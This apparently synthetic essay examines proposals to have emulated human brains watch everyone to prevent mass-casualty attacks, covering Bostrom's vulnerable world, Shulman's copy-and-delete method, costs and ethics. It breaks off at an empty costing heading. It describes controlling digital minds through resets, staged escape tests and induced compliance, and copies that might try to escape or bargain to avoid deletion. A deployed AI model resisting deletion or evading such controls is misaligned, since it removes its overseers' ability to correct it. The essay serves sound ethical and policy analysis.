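# Emulated watchers and the surveillance of everyone

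## The proposal to watch everyone, and the minds that might do it

Emulated watchers are a hypothetical police force made of software. Each watcher would be an emulation, a program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. It would observe people and report forbidden acts. Nobody yet knows how to build one. The idea belongs to the study of catastrophic risk, where it is one possible answer to the question of who would watch eight billion people if anybody could build a weapon of mass destruction at home.

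In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that somebody might have to watch everyone. Carl Shulman had briefly suggested in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that emulated minds could do it.

### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody could put it back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

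Bostrom's main example reruns nuclear history with one fact changed. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In the example, anybody can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the secret, but he cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads it. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt and the government closes the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists guess the reason, and scientists abroad discover the method on their own. The authorities can ban glassmaking and seize batteries, but pieces of glass are everywhere and no civilization would give up metal. Extortionists,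 nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the surviving governments turn to paid informants, police raids and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

From the story he draws the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion people, out of eight billion) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world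 order, and three features define it:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They lack surveillance and interception good enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
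- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The easy-nukes story illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. It would qualify if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities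 that come from the incentives of powerful states, from small harms by very large numbers of people, and from accidents. Monitoring individuals would do less to prevent these, so the case for watchers rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million. That fraction of eight billion is 8,000 people (the multiplication is not his), and if each of them destroyed a city, few cities would be left. He expects little from trying to shrink the group by changing what people want, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be. It may be about as likely that one attacker could kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain over several orders of magnitude, and halving the supply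 of attackers changes the odds only slightly. He suggests that it might remove 5 or 10 percent of the risk. A rough calculation, also not his, gives a similar figure. The range from one million deaths to eight billion spans about 3.9 powers of ten, and halving the residual covers 0.3 of one power, or about 8 percent of the range.

Threats of punishment do not deter people who accept their own destruction. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery. The remaining defense against a Type-1 vulnerability is preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. It would have to cover the whole world, because if one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that declines to monitor its citizens leaves everyone else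 exposed. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with strong global governance.

### The High-tech Panopticon

He illustrates what such policing could look like in a short vignette called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate at any time.

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Algorithms classify the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. When they detect something suspicious, they relay the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" reviews the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The officer may speak to the wearer through the tag, to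 ask for an explanation or a better view, or may dispatch an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The vignette also has safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

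The freedom officers are human, and no emulations appear in the scene, although Bostrom had co-written the standard technical roadmap for brain emulation eleven years before. In a note, he calls the details "for illustration only", explains that the Orwellian name is deliberate, and sketches a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized feed and at least ten of them must vote to pass it on to the authorities. The $140 per person per year he mentions is also an example, a price at which the whole system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

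Bostrom does not recommend building such a system. He writes that he offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He spends little space on the drawbacks because he thinks readers already know them, and he warns against taking this to mean they are weak. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball adds one narrow reason in favor. That reason supports a capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but not wider control over what people do.

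According to Bostrom, whether the system could stop an attack would depend on the weapon, in particular on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from conduct that nobody wants to forbid. The network would also take many years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning if a laboratory publishes a result one week and a blogger explains how to kill with it the next. He therefore considers building the capability early and leaving most of it switched off, but he grants that a system on standby would itself make oppression more likely.

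In the vignette, software monitors everyone and officers review only what it flags, so they never see a plot that the algorithms misclassify as cooking. Assigning an officer to every feed would solve this problem, but because officers sleep and take days off, a country would need more officers than it has residents.

### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following the 2008 roadmap by Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes inside it, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked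 about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

The difference matters for trust. An employer who has known a reliable guard for twenty years has some reason to trust a faithful emulation of that guard in a situation neither of them has faced before. The employer has less reason to trust a simulation that only imitates the guard's past conduct.

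An emulation would differ from a human officer in four ways. Its operator could copy it, and each copy would begin with the same skills, memories and loyalties. The operator could also save its exact state and restart it from there later, run it faster than a living brain with enough hardware or slow it down to save money, and delete it. Shulman combines these abilities in an example from ordinary work, in which an operator saves a worker's state at peak alertness, starts a copy for a task that takes less than an hour, deletes the copy when it finishes, and begins the next task with a fresh one. He leaves aside whether emulations would have experiences, because a program that behaves enough like a person could replace one in almost any mental job either way. For anyone who thinks they would have experiences, the deletions raise a moral question.

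### How far brain emulation has got

To emulate a brain, researchers need to record its activity, map its structure, and run a model built from both. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no one had completely recorded the brain activity of any animal. The best recordings covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch individual nerve impulses.

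Mapping has gone further. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the nervous system, or connectomes, for the roundworm and the adult fruit fly. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains in the same detail and are still checking the reconstructions. In mammals, the largest dense maps cover only about a cubic millimeter. The mouse map covers part of the visual cortex and has about 120,000 neurons. The human map covers less than a millionth of the brain, and by 2025 people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Januszewski and Jain write that modeling them "remains out of reach".

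Cost is another measure of the distance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That is a crude extrapolation, not their estimate. Mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva, which raises the figure, but the cost per neuron is still falling.

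Most of the interesting work on running brain models in 2026 has involved the fruit fly, and some of it has been oversold. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. Its own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model uses simplified neurons, largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and connects to the body through a few links that the team chose by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a real fly, move the legs. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that the company's creation was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Two weeks after the announcement, a group at the University of Washington attached a model of a roundworm's connectome to the same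 sort of fly body and trained it to walk too. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes researchers who suspect that almost any network would walk after training of that kind.

A later experiment avoids that objection by using an untrained network. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the map of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simulated cells, kept the neuron settings from an earlier published model, and put the network in a virtual body among walls and sources of odor. Over nine arenas it reached 95 percent of the 32 sources. That fell to 18 percent when they shuffled the wiring, leaving each cell with the same number and type of connections but different partners, and to 2 percent when they replayed the leg commands with the senses switched off.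 So the real wiring carries behavior, though not all of it. Of 15 pathways with known roles in the living fly, seven passed the team's tests outright. Before any adjustment, odors also activated 68 percent of the network's cells that form odor memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, and the team had to weaken one class of connections to bring the figure into range.

This work is impressive for a fly, but it is very far from emulating a night-shift guard. The fly models mostly leave out learning, mood and the chemistry that adjusts them, and a watcher's judgment and loyalty would depend on these. Projects on the human brain do not close the gap. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. These scans cannot pick out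 single neurons, and the result would be a simulation in the sense above.

Forecasts of when a human brain might be emulated are correspondingly imprecise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it "likely a few decades away". *Whole brain emulation*, from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes it as likely this century but adds that other forms of AI may arrive first and change the course of events.

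### One copy for every resident

Shulman wrote about the "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argued that economic competition would favor such groups because their members would accept deletion. Near the end of the paper, he considers what this would mean for government. A state could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, all with the same values, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work so that its loyalties had no time to drift. The state could then watch people in extreme detail, and he writes that "there might be one such copy for every other resident." In context this more naturally means one for each resident besides the copies themselves, though it could just about mean one for every second person, which would make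 little difference.

Shulman writes that a government could use the copies to prohibit the development of weapons of mass destruction, to enforce rules on experiments with emulations and on their reproduction, or to uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also use them to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he counts as a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The same staff, with the same training and access, could do any of these things, and Shulman does not say which he expects.

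Together, the two papers suggest an argument, which neither sets out in full, that a society able to run emulations should have them watch everyone. The argument needs six premises.

1. **A Type-1 vulnerability may open.** The argument does not need this to be certain, only likely enough to justify very costly precautions.
2. **Only universal monitoring would contain it.** Bostrom is more careful than this. He writes that such monitoring "may" be necessary, and he expects narrower measures, such as background checks in laboratories and a few closely supervised suppliers of synthetic DNA, to cover some of the cases.
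3. **The obstacle to universal monitoring is a lack of trustworthy attention.** Cameras and storage keep getting cheaper, while people who can understand what they see, and will not abuse it, remain scarce. The High-tech Panopticon hands most of the watching to ordinary software, so this premise fails if that software is good enough.
4. **Emulations could supply that attention.** The premise takes for granted that researchers will get from the fly to the human, and that tests could identify a person whose copies deserve the job.
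5. **They would do it better than the alternatives.** Those are human officers and AI systems that copy nobody's brain.
6. **The protection is worth the danger of repression.** Bostrom declines to rule on this for surveillance in general, and Shulman puts the protection and the danger in the same sentence.

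## How a force of emulated watchers would be made and run

The fourth premise, that emulations could supply trustworthy attention, requires more than a working emulation. A newly scanned mind has its owner's moods, habits and need for sleep, and its loyalty is untested. Shulman describes how an operator could turn one such mind into a large and uniform staff. The operator first has to choose a candidate and test copies of it, and can then repeatedly copy the mind, have each copy work briefly, and delete it. Shulman wrote mostly about ordinary workers, so applying the method to watchers requires some extrapolation.

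### Finding and testing the template

He expects the best candidates for copying to combine high productivity, the right values and a relaxed view of personal identity. A good watcher would have to pay attention through dull hours, believe in the job, and not mind that most of its copies will last an hour. Few people fit that description, but the operator needs only one as the template, the emulation from which all watchers of one kind are copied. It can search a whole country for that person and pay for the search once, whereas a police force of 100,000 has to hire many ordinary applicants.

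In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy of emulations and expects this sort of selection throughout it. He thinks most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", a clan being all the copies of one original human. He also expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to involve people at the height of their careers. An early template would then be someone who had given up their body to be emulated, which is good evidence of their commitment, though perhaps weaker evidence of their judgment.

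Copies have their clearest advantage over human recruits in testing. A recruit becomes wary after one or two staged bribes, but an operator can start the same saved state a thousand times and offer a different temptation each time, and no copy remembers the other tests. Shulman proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Direct observation would be hard. Even Hanson, who assumes that emulations work, assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganize them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He suggests that one emulation could read the surface of another's mind by putting its own matching brain areas into the same state. Two copies of one template might do this well because their brains are nearly the same, though the method would probably reveal a passing resentment more easily than a settled disloyalty.

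Tests in staged situations can't rule out rare failures. If a template passes a million independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by a standard rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence. One-to-one watching of eight billion people takes about 70 trillion watcher-hours a year. If one hour in a thousand held a real temptation, such as a bribe or a desperate plea, a failure rate of three in a million would produce about 210,000 failures a year. More tests could lower the maximum plausible rate, but only for temptations like those in the tests, and real criminals would think of others.

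Hanson's emulations also agree to enter occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so any emulation in an unusual situation suspects a test and behaves well. A watcher who received a strange offer, for example, would assume it came from an inspector.

The operator could also use copies to improve the template. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. He also considers altering the software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery, and expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Producing a good template might therefore involve discarding many copies, some of them damaged.

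### What the reset is for

Saving the template at its most alert deals with fatigue, since each copy starts from that state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour, because people tire, lose concentration, get bored and do no work while asleep. Hanson's estimate is lower. He estimates that short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose any chance to learn from the work.

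Deleting the copy after its hour deals with the other weaknesses of human guards. Each copy starts fresh, so fatigue and boredom don't build up over many shifts. A copy with 40 minutes left has little use for money, so a briber would have to offer something that outlasts it, such as help for the original person's family. Above all, the reset limits value drift, the gradual change of a copy's aims or loyalties through its own experience. The operator has tested only the saved state. A copy that has run for an hour is still very close to that state, so the test results still apply to it, but they might not apply to a copy that has run for a year.

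All this assumes that the copy accepts its own deletion. A copy that dreaded deletion would have good reason to spend its hour trying to escape or bargain. This is why Shulman is interested in superorganisms, whose members accept deletion. He thinks their motive does not matter, whether it is a theory of personal identity, patriotism or a belief that the replacement will do more good. He adds that even a selfish emulation would have a reason to encourage this attitude, because if it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care about each other.

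Such a workforce would be hard to hold to account. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative principles, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that legal systems rely on people's fear of personal punishment. Members of a group who are willing to sacrifice themselves lack that fear, so the law might have to penalize the group's goals or whoever created it. Jailing a watcher who abused someone at the end of a shift would be useless, but a court could punish the operator or order the template's retirement.

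### A plot that takes three months

Watchers run for short spells are well suited to catching short offenses. A fresh, alert watcher would do well at noticing somebody assembling a device on the kitchen table, but slow preparation is harder to detect.

A man might spend three months preparing for an attack. He rents a lock-up garage, stops seeing his friends, buys laboratory glassware a few pieces at a time and gives away his dog. Each act has an innocent explanation. If the watchers are reset every hour, 2,160 of them watch him in turn, and the one who sees him give away the dog does not know about the garage.

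Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million is preparing an attack, about the share Bostrom thinks might want to. One plotter drops 30 clues, one every three days. Each clue is twice as common among plotters as among everyone else, so each doubles the odds that he is a plotter. What a watcher can conclude then depends on how many clues it remembers together.

| Watcher's memory | Clues it can combine | Chance that the man is a plotter |
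|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 at most | about 1 in 500,000 |
| One week | 2 or 3 | at best about 1 in 125,000 |
| One month | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two months | 20 | about even |
| Three months | 30 | about 99.9 percent |

Neither the hourly watcher nor the weekly one has anything to report. The calculation overstates the advantage of long memories because it treats the clues as independent, when in life they often have one cause. A man who is moving abroad, for example, may rent storage, lose touch with friends and give away his dog. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is so large that most of it would remain in a more realistic calculation.

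The obvious remedy is to let the watcher remember. A watcher who spent three months with one man would know him better than most of his relatives do. It would see him ill, hear him joke with his daughter, and perhaps come to like, pity or detest him. He would also know it was there, and a careful plotter could set out to charm it. Nobody knows how fast an emulation's loyalties would change under these conditions. Human officers mostly stay loyal for years, which suggests that a three-month posting is not reckless. But suppose that one watcher in a thousand turned within three months, and that 8,000 people were plotting. About eight plotters would have a sympathetic watcher, not counting any who had won theirs over on purpose.

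Frequent resets do not fully protect emulated watchers from manipulation. Even if a new copy takes over every hour, it has the same mind as the last one and remembers nothing of a plotter's earlier approaches. He can try a sad story on Monday and a political argument on Tuesday, keep each attempt mild enough to pass as conversation, and learn what works. Bostrom and Shulman describe a stronger version of this attack, in which an attacker who has a copy of a digital mind experiments on it to find its weak points and then uses them against every copy.

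Watchers working short spells could keep some long-term memory by each writing notes for the next. But each watcher would have to judge what to record before anyone knew what mattered, and would probably leave out the dog. Notes also pass on feelings. If one copy writes "harmless, had a bad year, go easy on him", its sympathy reaches the next two thousand.

The watchers could instead pass on a single number, the odds so far that the person is a plotter, which each one updates. In theory this recovers everything in the bottom row of the table. In practice the watchers would hand the number over 2,160 times. If every watcher set the odds 1 percent too high, an innocent man's odds would multiply by about two billion in three months, enough to make him look almost certainly guilty. If they set the odds too low by a similar amount, the error would cancel the evidence from all 30 clues. Copies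 of one template would tend to err in the same direction, so their errors would accumulate.

Shulman has a method for jobs that need more knowledge than a copy can learn in one short run. The operator lets a copy learn the background, saves it, and starts the short-lived workers from that saved state. This works well for a factory process, but a resident's life keeps changing, so the operator would have to update the saved state every day or so. After three months of updates, each watcher started from it would remember three months with him. Running the watcher faster would not help, because drift depends on how much the watcher experiences, not on how much time passes outside.

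A better compromise might be to add a second kind of watcher. The hourly copies would record only facts, such as purchases, journeys and meetings. Once a day, a fresh copy of the template would spend two hours searching the last three months of these records for patterns, and the operator would then delete it too. This would add about 8 percent to the workforce. The reviewer would have no time to grow fond of the person being watched, but it would also miss things that only an acquaintance notices, for instance that the person has stopped humming.

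If the operator wanted some watchers with long memories, it could check them against the template. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. A fresh copy could question one that had been running for three months and decide whether to keep trusting it. This would probably catch a dramatic change in the watcher's views, but a watcher that had changed slowly, with good reasons at every step, might persuade the examiner too.

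### Whether deletion is death

Shulman's 2010 paper left open whether the watchers would have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman hold that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. Giving each of eight billion residents a watcher that is reset every hour would mean about 70 trillion deletions a year. If each deletion is a death, no plausible benefit seems large enough to justify them.

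Shulman doubts that deleting an emulation and replacing it with a recent copy is a death, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of such links over time. On a view like this, Shulman writes, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Hanson expects emulations themselves to think this way, and to regard a short-lived copy as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember.

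Shulman cites a 2009 survey asking philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. As Shulman points out, that case concerns someone's future self. The copy that replaces a deleted watcher is more like a sibling, since both descend from the same saved state and the new one inherits nothing from the hour the old one ran. A philosopher who would use the machine might therefore still object to deleting and replacing watchers.

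The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore it from a backup. In his view, deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. The operator always keeps the template, so this test would let it freely delete watchers that have few memories of their own. The test gives a watcher with three months of memories, the kind that could catch the plotter, a better claim to be spared, because those memories exist nowhere else.

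Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to think that deleting a copy could be a serious harm. The copy may be psychologically mature but only minutes old, with a potentially very long life ahead of it. If dying young is a great deprivation for someone who could have lived long, such a copy may have an especially strong claim to more life or to compensation. And if death is bad in itself, rapid turnover causes more of that harm per year of life. They also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person.

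Shulman also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on a theory of identity. He writes that a soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, provided that other copies can take up her projects and commitments. This explains how a sane person could accept the job, but it is weaker as a justification. Soldiers accept a risk of death, usually for something that seems urgent at the time, whereas a watcher would face certain deletion after an hour of watching a stranger who was nearly always doing something harmless, such as sleeping or washing dishes. The sacrifice makes sense only to someone who thinks of the whole force and what it prevents, so the operator would have to find a template who thinks that way.

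Storing the watchers would soften the problem by turning deletion into an indefinite pause. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced current AI systems keep the full final state of each instance they shut down, so that it could be revived later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. Doing the same for watchers would leave the authorities with 70 trillion stored minds a year that have some claim to revival. It would also preserve the memories whose erasure might otherwise protect the privacy of the people watched.

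### Consent and the story of Emma

Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI capable of informed consent to work without that consent. They add that consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult. Somebody may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself, because employers want such workers, until its copies form "an enormous exploited underclass".

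In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks employers would copy humble workaholics who have no personal lives and serve without complaint, rather than normal, many-sided people. He finds this reassuring because docile emulations would not threaten humanity. But a docile watcher would also carry out bad orders. Hanson expects employers to rarely use pain on emulations because they rarely use it on workers now. Caplan replies that employers avoid it now because free workers would quit. Masters of slave laborers used pain freely, he notes, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

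If the operator finds someone who already believes in the work and would say so without pressure, that person's consent is real. The main worry is then scale, because one person's unusual tolerance would set the working conditions for billions of copies. If the operator instead adjusts a mind until it agrees, the agreement is worth much less.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that, in 2080, builds a compliant emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as an incoherent average of them all and passes through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think, the company tests her by tricking her into believing that she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It erases her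 memory regularly even when she behaves well, so that she cannot form plans. It induces stress or fear alongside unwelcome thoughts until she stops having them, and it teaches her to avoid reflecting on her own values. It also finds that she does office work best when she believes that she has just had a nap and a nice vacation.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several of these are steps in Shulman's method, described more harshly. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement wrongs Emma as it would wrong an innocent prisoner, however pleasant the prison. Altering her is wrong because it bypasses the ordinary ways a person forms beliefs. Monitoring her is wrong because the company cannot ask for her consent first, since it needs to see how she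 thinks when she believes nobody is looking. If she would agree to it later, that is only because deception and manipulation shaped her. They compare her to citizens of an extreme totalitarian regime that watches their thoughts as well as their actions. An operator of emulated watchers would monitor them more closely than they monitor the public.

They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should delay until they have resolved these problems. They do not say that ethical treatment is impossible. In their view, the company would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's.

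The company could answer that holding back would lead to something worse, such as a less scrupulous rival getting there first. Bradley and Saad reply that people have excused many atrocities this way, and that the excuse itself helps drive the race between rivals. A government trying to prevent billions of deaths would have a stronger argument than a firm seeking market share, but it would still have to show that it had no gentler way to prevent them.

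Unlike Shulman's template, Emma starts with no settled values, so her makers have to install them. A template copied from a single adult volunteer already has values, and the operator only has to find out what they are, so much of the brainwashing becomes unnecessary. The template might still go through confused early stages like Emma's, because the first attempts to run any human emulation will probably go wrong, and the emulated person cannot have agreed to that particular experience.

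### What watching does to people

Evidence on the work itself comes from content moderators, who review violent, sexual and abusive material for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 of them, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On questionnaires, 26 percent scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, 48.5 percent scored above the cutoff for depression, and 69 percent reported moderate or severe physical symptoms such as headaches. They recalled an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

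The survey had no comparison group, but a smaller study by the same team did. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or did technical support, and trained interviewers assessed everyone. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but only one met the criteria at interview, so the questionnaire figures from the larger survey probably overstate how many moderators would be diagnosed. Interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, at about 5 out of 80 compared with almost 0 for the other group. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is very uncertain because the study was so small.

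Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, so it is less likely that only the unhappy replied. About 24 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35 percent in earlier anonymous online surveys. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But of the 89 who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

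Emulated watchers would only partly resemble moderators. Moderators see material that someone has already flagged, while a watcher assigned to one resident would mostly see ordinary life, including about eight hours of sleep. Resets would also remove one source of harm, since a copy that lasts an hour cannot have a flashback a week later. Gauthier and colleagues found that distress over the worst intrusive memory predicted symptoms better than daily hours of exposure did, so this benefit would be substantial. A habit of negative thinking was the strongest predictor among personal traits, and an operator could select a template without it. That finding needs some caution because depression questionnaires also measure negative thoughts.

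Resets would not spare watchers the experience of the hour they spent watching. With one watcher for every person, every murder, suicide and beating of a child would have a live witness who knew exactly what was happening. Some copies would have no separate existence beyond that hour.

### The willing template

Defenders of emulated watchers have a good reply to much of this. The person copied could be a retired detective who has done the job, believes in it and thinks about identity as Parfit did. She agrees in advance to staged tests, as volunteers in medical trials agree that they may receive a placebo. Every copy starts rested, in good spirits and with a fresh memory of having agreed. An hour of attentive work in a good mood, for a cause she would choose again, is better than many hours that people live through now. It would be hard to argue that refusing her offer is kind to her.

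Bostrom and Shulman's principles allow this. They hold that designing a mind with specific motivations is not generally wrong, that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it, and that such minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their time in states better than neutral. They would also rule out creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it approves, because its approval could be engineered. The detective meets these conditions as long as her operator keeps its promises.

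Bradley and Saad discuss two thought experiments that take the idea further. In one, a machine produces people who want above all to serve. In the other, a conscious space probe joyfully plunges into the Sun to collect data, believing that its mission expresses its deepest values. Their main answer is that nobody could make Emma this way, because her values come from long, manipulative training. That answer doesn't apply to the detective, who brings her own values, but two of their other objections do. They think it is wrong to create a mind whose only purpose is to undergo a test, even if it wants to, and the method requires many such minds. They also think a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them, and an hour of watching somebody else leaves little time for that.

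A decent operator could partly meet the second of these objections by keeping one copy of the detective running as a continuing person, with pay, holidays and full access to reports on how her copies were faring, and by letting her stop the making of new ones. Hanson expects emulations with a veto over copying to feel more ownership of their existence. But a government that relied on the watchers to prevent mass murder would be reluctant to let one person switch them off. It could recruit several templates so that losing one would not matter much, but then each one's refusal would have less effect.

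A refusal from a single copy would be easier to honor. If a watcher changes its mind forty minutes in, the operator can pause it, store it and start another within moments. The reasons for the refusal matter more. If several copies turn against the work after seeing the same sort of thing, they have learned something the detective they were copied from did not know when she agreed. The next reset erases that knowledge unless someone has written it down and told her.

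## How many watchers, and what they would cost

Even with a willing template, a government must be able to afford to run her copies. Watching one person around the clock would take about 4.2 human officers, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them. Watching eight billion people would take about 34 billion officers, roughly four times the human population. Emulations that the operator resets every hour need no sleep or holidays, so one running watcher per person is enough.

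### Thirteen minutes a week

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had more staff relative to population than any other secret police on record. Historians usually put its strength in 1989 at about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, in a country of some 16.4 million. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants, or one for every 59 if informers are counted. Watching everybody around the clock would have taken 69 million people, about 250 times the number of employees and informers combined.

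If all 91,000 Stasi employees had spent 40 hours a week watching people, each inhabitant would have received 13 minutes of attention a week. The real figure was much lower, because many employees guarded buildings, checked passports, opened mail or kept files. Informers cost little because they mostly had other jobs and reported on workmates and neighbors they would have met anyway. Together, employees and informers were enough to make a whole country wary, but only because the Stasi could choose whom to watch. Choosing this way can miss a plotter whom nobody suspects, which one-to-one watching is meant to prevent.

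### A budget of 1.6 cents an hour

Bostrom's illustrative price of $140 per person per year comes to $1.12 trillion for eight billion people, under 1 percent of world output. Spread over the 8,766 hours in a year, $140 is about 1.6 cents per hour of watching, a calculation Bostrom does not make. Even a human guard paid $2 an hour would cost 125 times as much.

The rest of this section assumes that all of Bostrom's $140 goes to the watchers. This overstates their budget, because the $140 also has to pay for cameras, data transmission, storage and software.

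### What an emulated hour costs

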